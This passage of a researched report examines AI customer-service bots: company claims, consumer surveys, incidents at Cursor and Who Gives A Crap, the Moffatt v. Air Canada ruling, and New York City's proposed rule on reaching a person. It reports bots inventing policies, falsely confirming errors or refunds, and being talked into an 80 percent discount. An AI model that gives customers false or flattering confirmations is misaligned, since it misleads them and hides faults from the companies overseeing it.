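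Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, also said that the assistant had saved $60 million. Yet the company's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Both figures can be right, because spending rose by 19 percent while the number of active users rose by 32 percent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 percent. It is unclear how much of that fall was due to the bot, and any such saving depends on an estimate of how many people Klarna would otherwise have needed.

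The consulting firm Bain gives evidence on which requests to automate. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) uses ratings by American bank and telecom customers. Simple tasks handled digitally, such as ordering checks, generally scored between 40 and 50. Scores for complex ones, such as a fraudulent charge, sometimes fell to around zero or below. (Bain describes the scale as running from 0 to 100, but net promoter scores, which measure how willing customers are to recommend a company, run from −100 to 100.)

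Bain's explanation is that people won't accept a refusal from a machine. If an employee refuses to reverse a fee, the customer may argue, ask for a supervisor and eventually move on, but a customer who is refused by a bot will insist on talking to a person. If Bain is right, even a bot that correctly and honestly says no will have to hand over many of these customers. Bain's scores aren't enough to confirm this, because they cover apps and websites as well as bots. Bain also gives no scores for complex problems that staff handled from the start, and those scores might also be low.

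All of these figures come from companies with something to gain. Klarna was preparing to go public for much of this period, and Bain sells both advice and the ratings service behind its numbers. The figures are reasonable grounds for using bots on routine requests, but weak evidence of how many problems bots solve.

### What customers say in surveys

The best-known survey figure comes from Qualtrics, which sells AI agents and software for measuring customer experience. It surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. The share was about a quarter as high for AI in general.

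The one in five who saw no benefit are a share of the people who had used AI for customer service, not of all 20,000. Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report* says that 73 percent of customers use AI, but only about 20 percent appear to have used it for customer service. That is about 4,000 people if the 20 percent refers to everyone, or about 3,000 if it refers only to AI users, so between about 600 and 800 people saw no benefit.

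What Qualtrics calls a failure rate is the share of users who said AI "did not provide any benefit at all", according to CX Dive. It doesn't measure whether the AI solved their problem. Someone whose problem was solved might give this answer if they thought a person would have been just as quick. A customer who still believed a false confirmation would probably report a benefit. The result also means that more than 80 percent of users reported some benefit.

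In the same survey, only 29 percent of consumers said they told the company directly after a bad experience, and 30 percent said they told nobody, up nine points since 2021. A company that assumes silence means a case was resolved will therefore count some unhappy customers as satisfied.

Qualtrics ran a second survey between December 2025 and January 2026, in which 7,001 people in seven countries rated their latest customer service contact. In its report, *The future of customer service* (2026), AI scored 4.41 for friendliness, level with the best of the other channels, but 4.08 for understanding the problem, slightly below the average of 4.16 across all channels.

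When an issue went unresolved, customers' ratings for understanding fell from 4.44 to 2.78, a larger drop than for knowledge or friendliness. Qualtrics concludes that poor understanding is the leading cause of unresolved issues, but customers who don't get what they want may also decide afterwards that the bot never understood them. The survey still supports Qualtrics' advice to look beyond containment, which measures only whether the AI handled the conversation.

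Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American adults in spring 2026. In Parloa's *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands* (2026), 55.5 percent said they would give an automated system less than three minutes before asking for a person. More than half had tried to get around a chatbot or an automated phone menu. Of those who had tried, 44 percent had yelled "human" or "person" into the phone, and 17 percent had sworn.

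"Talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" was the most common main complaint, at 25.9 percent, followed by long hold times at 22.8 percent. With 1,001 respondents, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. The survey also mixes chatbots with old phone menus, so it can't show how people feel about bots that run on language models.

Parloa's most hopeful finding is that 85 percent of respondents said they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their issue nine times out of ten. Most of them have probably never used such a system, so they were predicting how they would react. Nine out of ten is also a high standard, since the bot in the example of 1,000 conversations solved five problems out of ten.

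Both companies benefit if managers worry about bad service, because Qualtrics sells ways to measure it and Parloa sells a replacement for older systems. These interests may have influenced which questions they asked and which results they put in their headlines, though that doesn't make the answers false. The Dutch consumers' association, which sells neither, also found widespread frustration, but its figures have problems too.

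### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna promoted its bot heavily in 2024, saying it did the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure was an estimate of the amount of work, which Siemiatkowski described to CBS News as "equivalent work", so it doesn't mean that 700 people lost their jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna also presented its earnings with an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski, who said he wanted to prove that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

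In May 2025, Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski wanted an "Uber type" workforce and said customers should always be able to speak to a human.

Accounts differ on whether Klarna had laid off workers. CX Dive wrote that it did so when it introduced the bot. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that the whole company shrank from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 because it didn't replace those who left. Klarna had also frozen hiring, so even without layoffs, it would have been hard to add staff for difficult cases.

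The reason for the change is also disputed. *A customer support AI went rogue (Goldman, 2025)* quotes Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, who said that Klarna had given up on replacing all its human agents after complaints about made-up answers. He had no connection to Klarna and offered no evidence. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the bot couldn't handle complicated questions. She thought Klarna had cut costs without considering the long-term effect on customers. Her account is a better fit for Klarna's decision to hire people, but she is also an outsider, and Klarna claimed that satisfaction had not dropped.

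Klarna kept the bot, which many retellings leave out. In November 2025, six months after the supposed retreat, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year. The company reported that customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents. This comparison favors the bot if it gets the easy questions and staff get the rest.

### Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts

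In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the decision in August. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs were not redundant, and that the bank had apologized.

According to *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, by the staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, the bank had claimed that the bot reduced the number of calls. Union members said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union says management then admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. *CBA reverses AI-driven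 job cuts after Fair Work challenge (2025)*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also says the bank conceded workloads had increased.

Later versions presented this as a failure of the bot. The Market Online wrote that the bank had expected the bot to cut calls by 2,000 a week and that "the opposite happened". But more calls don't prove that the bot failed. If demand rose by 5,000 calls a week for some other reason and the bot took 2,000 of them, staff would still have 3,000 more to answer. The bot may also have done badly and caused people to call again. Neither the bank nor the union has published the figures that would show which happened. The documented error is a bad forecast of how many staff the bank needed.

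The bank kept automating after the reversal. The union announced about 300 further job cuts in February 2026. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports about 120 more in April, only six of which the union linked to automation. In May, chief executive Matt Comyn wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

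In July 2026, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats had lost their jobs. They worked for Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg. The article also said that by May the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a human employee.

The bank's own figure is a little lower and more narrowly defined. In iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, a manager estimates that about 84.6 percent of the conversations customers began in self-service messaging in May were "resolved end-to-end" without moving to another channel. This sounds close to containment. If the figure includes customers who stopped replying, it has the same weakness as the shop's 70 percent, and the bank could again be cutting staff based on a number that doesn't show how much help customers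 still need.

### Cursor and Who Gives A Crap

In April 2025, a bug logged Cursor customers out when they switched devices. When they asked support why, a bot named Sam replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then apologized on Reddit for the AI bot's incorrect response and said that the company was investigating the bug.

The invented policy therefore misinformed customers and also explained away a real fault that Cursor needed to know about. If a customer read Sam's email and cancelled without replying, the case would have counted as an assumed resolution under a rule like Intercom's.

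Goldman described a "wave of cancellations", but the evidence for this is a set of online posts by users, and Cursor didn't answer her request for comment. She also quotes Melanie Warrick, a customer who had a problem with the software unrelated to the login policy. Warrick got stuck in a conversation loop in which support sent her the same canned and probably AI-generated answer several times, and she stopped using the product. The article came out within days of the incident, too early to show whether Cursor made lasting changes to its support.

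In July 2026, a customer service bot at the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap confirmed a typo in the number of rolls in a customer's subscription. The company was raising the price of 48 rolls from $66 to $69.50, about 5 percent, but one customer's email gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls. The bot wrote that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls and apologized for the unclear message, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*.

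CXM and Mitchell present this as an AI agent lying to a customer. CXM suggests the bot would rather agree than admit it wasn't sure. That is possible, but the bot may also have had nothing to check the email against, or its price data may have contained the same mistake. The company told reporters it had found and corrected the root cause, but didn't say what it was. In either case, a bot that looked up the subscription in a correct order system whenever a customer disputed a price would have caught the error.

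Who Gives A Crap went further than the other three companies. It shut the bot down immediately and sent the customer a correction. According to Mitchell, the company was still deciding in mid-July what part AI should play in its customer support.

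## What the law requires of companies that use service bots

Who Gives A Crap corrected its bot's mistake without a legal order. Other companies may be held legally responsible for what their bots say, and they may have to let customers reach a person and tell them when they are talking to a bot. Responsibility for a bot's statements comes mostly from laws older than chatbots, but the most detailed rule on reaching a person is still a proposal.

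| Law or rule | Status in late November 2026 | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, in Canadian law | In force | A customer relies on a careless false statement and loses money | The customer, by bringing a claim |
| US federal consumer financial laws | In force | A financial company breaks an existing duty, such as handling disputes | The CFPB |
| New York City's Consumer Protection Law | In force | A deceptive trade practice | The city's consumer agency |
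| New York City's customer service rule | Proposed | A business uses an automated system for customer service | The same agency |
| New York City's POWER Act | Proposed | An unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practice | Customers, workers, small businesses and nonprofits, by suing |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

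Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a trip to Toronto. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on the page it linked to, the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned an employee, who said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Nobody produced evidence that they discussed applying after travel.

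Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued, briefly and without explanation, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the bot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The idea that the bot was a separate entity was Rivers's reading of the argument, although PYMNTS and other outlets present it as the airline's own words.

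He rejected it because the bot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, since customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Air Canada's last defense was a term in its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

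Rivers found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages were C$20 too low because Rivers made two C$10 addition errors, one in the fares Moffatt had paid and one in the reduced fares.

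### What the ruling does and does not settle

A small-claims decision like *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind the courts, in British Columbia or elsewhere. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, acknowledges that it is "not a court decision" but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In an email thread among law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis and expected it to be the first of many such cases.

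The missing contract term could have been an entire agreement clause, a statement that the written contract contains everything the two sides agreed to. The ruling doesn't settle whether such a clause would protect a company from its bot's mistakes, or whether a court would enforce it against a consumer.

The decision also settles little about language models. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the bot used AI at all. Moffatt consulted the bot 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, so it was probably scripted. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

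Rivers's main argument applies equally to a language model on a company's website, but what counts as reasonable care may differ. A company can read everything a scripted bot will say in advance, but it can only test samples of what a language model writes. A court might excuse an error that good testing would have missed, or it might expect more care from a company that chose a less predictable system, particularly if the company could have checked the bot's claim against its own record.

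PYMNTS wrote in 2026 that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model says, but the only ruling it cites is Moffatt. Its other example, Cursor's invented device policy, ended in an apology on Reddit. Insurers do take the risk seriously. Since May 2025, a Lloyd's of London product offered through the startup Armilla has covered court claims over underperforming AI products.

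### How the reasoning applies to a false refund confirmation

Moffatt concerned a false statement about a rule. A customer who received a false "Your refund has been processed" would have to prove the same five points:

| What the customer must show | In Moffatt | With a false refund confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | The airline was selling the customer a service | The shop sold the customer goods |
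| The statement was untrue or misleading | It contradicted the airline's rule | The payment record contains no refund |
| The company was careless | It took no reasonable care to make the bot accurate | It sent the message without checking the record |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | The customer had no reason to doubt the bot | The customer stopped asking for the money |
| Relying on it caused a loss | The customer bought tickets at full price | This depends on what the customer did next |

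The last point is likely to be the hardest. Suppose the shop owes a customer $60 for a returned kettle. The customer can claim that money regardless of what the bot said. The bot's false confirmation adds to the claim only if it caused a further loss. For example, the customer may have paid a bill believing the refund had arrived and run up a $30 overdraft charge, or missed the deadline for disputing the purchase with the card company.

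If the shop's policy doesn't allow the refund, the customer may get nothing. Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, and without it this customer would have had no refund either. The result would change if the customer had thrown the kettle away because of the bot's message.

A legal claim over a fake case number is even harder to make. Fisk Bennett, the Facebook user who complained to Washington's attorney general, would have to show what he lost by waiting for a reply to a ticket that didn't exist.

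Another legal argument, which Hinojosa proposes in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post for a student law journal, could hold the company to its bot's promises through the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a company can be bound by an agent who had no permission to make a deal if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent had permission. A chat window with the company's logo, offered as the official way to get help, might be enough.

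Hinojosa's example comes from a February 2026 Reddit post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its bot to offer a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 percent, the bot produced a coupon code. The ordering system didn't accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

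That customer would have trouble showing a reasonable belief that the bot could give 80 percent off. Moffatt, who asked one ordinary question, would find it much easier. Apparent authority also applies more easily to a promise such as "We will refund you $60" than to "Your refund has been processed", which describes something that has supposedly happened. A court might still treat the second statement as approval of the refund.

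Hinojosa considers the objection that such liability would make companies slower to adopt new technology. She answers that companies choose the bot and can monitor it, while customers can't tell which of its promises are authorized. That is a good reason to make the company pay for ordinary mistakes, but a weaker one when a customer has deliberately talked the bot into the mistake.

Evidence may decide many of these cases. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the bot's answer. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed it would not have helped the airline and accepted the C$380 figure from the phone call. A shop that can't produce its chat log or payment record could lose in the same way.

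### Bots that block help at banks

Few customers will bring a claim over $60, so public agencies do much of the enforcement. In its 2023 report on chatbots in banking, the CFPB relied on existing law, under which a bot must comply with the same federal consumer financial laws as the process it replaces, and the company may be liable if it doesn't. The bureau was concerned that a bot might give inaccurate information, fail to protect customers' data, or fail to recognize when a customer is invoking a legal right.

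A bank has to recognize a dispute before it can investigate it, so a bot can keep customers from getting an investigation they have a right to. Suppose a scripted bot starts the process only when it finds the word "dispute". If a customer writes "I never bought this", they have raised a dispute, but the bank doesn't start investigating. A bot that uses a language model would probably recognize this as a dispute, but it could tell the customer it had opened one without doing so, and the bank still wouldn't be investigating.

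The CFPB warned that bots which keep customers from human support can lead to violations, though it did not treat a conversation loop as illegal in itself. The importance of a loop therefore depends on what it prevents the customer from doing. Being unable to find out when a branch opens wastes some time, but a customer who can't reach anybody to pay a credit card bill may face a late fee and a mark on their credit report.

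According to a footnote, the report imposes no obligations and doesn't interpret any regulation or statute, so a bank can't break the law merely by departing from it. A change of policy at the bureau wouldn't change the underlying laws either, although it might give banks less reason to fear enforcement.

None of this amounts to a general right to speak to a person. Under one federal credit rule, lenders generally may not charge a fee for a method of payment but may charge for expedited service by a live representative, according to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. The rule doesn't require lenders to have a representative available.

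### New York City's proposed right to reach a person

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would create such a right. Gold (2026) reported in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration aimed the rule at "doom loops", the phrase the CFPB had used three years earlier. Lawmakers in 37 states had introduced more than 120 chatbot bills, but none had focused on customer service in this way, according to La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana*.

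The rule would cover scripted bots and automated phone lines as well as bots that run on language models. It could also reach businesses outside the city that serve its residents. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) lists three things it would forbid:

- failing to disclose promptly that the customer is dealing with an automated system
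- advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending customers to menus that don't address their question, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information"
- failing to offer a way to reach a person

The transfer has to take a single step, such as pressing a button, giving a voice command or choosing a menu option. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that the customer would not have to give a reason or go through more automated steps. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business may instead tell the customer how to get human help later, for instance by phone, email or leaving a message with a stated response time.

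A business that provided neither would face a rebuttable presumption that it had acted deceptively and unconscionably. It would have to show that the practice hadn't misled anyone, without the agency first having to prove that it had.

Businesses would also have to keep machine-readable records of these conversations for at least three years. Such records could help a customer prove what a bot said, but the CFPB warned that chat logs can contain sensitive personal details. It described a 2018 attack in which hackers got into Ticketmaster UK's payments page through its chatbot supplier. The attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed the details of 60,000 payment cards.

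The penalties start at $525 for a first violation and rise to $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones. Customers could also receive compensation. Private lawsuits may be a greater threat to a large company. According to the National Law Review, the POWER Act, a separate bill that Mamdani announced on October 6, could let customers sue over violations of the rule, with statutory penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per customer, 1,000 customers could claim up to $2.5 million.

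The agency already enforces a city law against deceptive practices, and might be able to use it against a company whose bot falsely confirms refunds. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) explains that the agency can't yet act against a practice that is unconscionable but not deceptive without making a rule about it. Openly offering customers no human help could be such a practice.

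The customer service rule was still a proposal on November 26, when WilmerHale's article appeared. The proposal has no effective date. The National Law Review and La Nación give November 19 as the date of the public hearing, while Legal 500 gives December 18. According to the National Law Review, the agency might have the rule in place before the holiday shopping season.

### Who and what the rule would miss

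The rule may exempt some of the companies with the best-documented problems. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not cover businesses under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. The National Law Review says that questions remain about whether banks would be exempt.

The proposal also defines customer service as help with an inquiry "in relation to the sale or purchase of a good or service". Someone locked out of a free social media account may not have bought anything, so the definition might exclude them.

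The right to reach a person would most help customers stuck in conversation loops, because they know they need help. It should also help when a bot falsely claims to have transferred a customer to a person, as long as the transfer button works independently of the language model. But a customer who believes a false refund confirmation has no reason to press the button.

The ban on erroneous information might cover false confirmations, but it is unclear whether a single one would be enough, because the words "repeatedly and unreasonably" may apply to wrong answers as well as to useless menus. The proposal would also stop a business from blaming its technology for unlawful conduct, so the city's agency could answer an argument like Air Canada's much as Rivers did.

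### Telling customers that they are talking to a bot

The New York proposal would require companies to disclose at the start of a conversation that the customer is talking to a bot. This may have been unclear to the customer who complained to the CFPB that two chat agents had failed to open a dispute. The disclosure would also keep customers from mistaking a bot for an employee because it has a human name, as happened with Cursor's "Sam".

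Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The state's draft rules for the act cover disclosure, age checks, protections for minors, prohibited content and annual reports. Most of these subjects have little to do with refunds, so a shop with customers in Colorado should check whether the act's definition of a chatbot includes its service bot.

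Telling customers that they're talking to a bot doesn't remove a company's responsibility for what the bot says. Both sides in Moffatt accepted that the customer had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found that the customer could reasonably believe the bot's answer. Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers of an AI tool's limitations. A specific warning such as "This assistant can't change orders that have shipped" could help. Hinojosa argues that a general disclaimer shouldn't protect a company that presents the bot as its official customer service, and Rivers's reasoning supports this view.

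### Arguments over cost and waiting times

Samuel Levine, who heads the New York agency, told reporters that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and to obstruct refunds, as Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. He fears that AI will make this worse. The city cited older research from the consulting firm Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of returns or cancellations but only 17 percent of billing disputes, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*.

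The CFPB gave reasons to doubt that companies would provide that help just to keep their customers. People usually discover how good a bank's customer service is only after they have signed up and something has gone wrong. They often can't choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company. The bureau also suggested that a company may prefer a bot because it is less likely than an employee to waive a fee.

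Business groups object to the cost and vagueness of the new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has criticized a set of AI bills before the New York City Council, which are separate from the agency's rule. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues that the bills' definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could include ordinary customer service tools that pose little risk. He also wants clear standards before enforcement begins, and says that most small businesses in New York worry about having to follow a patchwork of state laws on AI and privacy. The agency's announcement of its own rule lists no exemption for small businesses, according to Under30CEO.

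Easier transfers can also mean longer waits. Suppose one employee handles cases that take six minutes on average and arrive at random. If the employee is busy for a share u of the time, a standard formula gives the average wait in minutes:

6 × u / (1 − u)

When the employee is busy 60 percent of the time, the wait is 9 minutes. If a transfer button brings in a third more cases, the employee is busy 80 percent of the time and the wait rises to 24 minutes. Larger teams have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as the staff get close to being busy all the time.

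Some of those extra customers would have got an answer from the bot in a minute. Others would have given up, so the longer queue is partly made up of problems that did not show up in the company's containment rate before. The company can hire more staff, which may raise prices, or improve the bot so that fewer people press the button. It could also let the queue grow and rely on the exception for unreasonably long waits, and customers might then get only an email address.

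Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether reaching a person will solve the problem if that person has to follow a script or lacks the authority to act. He also warns that compliance costs could raise prices. His first objection is a reason to give staff more authority, but the proposed rule wouldn't require this, so a business could promptly transfer every customer to an employee who can't issue a refund.

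Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked Bloomberg Law how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. Companies struggle with the same question when they count resolved cases. An inspector can mostly check the duty to offer a transfer without answering it, by testing the button. But to enforce the ban on useless or erroneous answers against false confirmations, the agency would have to compare the bot's messages with the company's order and payment records. The records that businesses would have to keep include the conversations, but neither the National Law Review nor Infobae mentions order and payment data.
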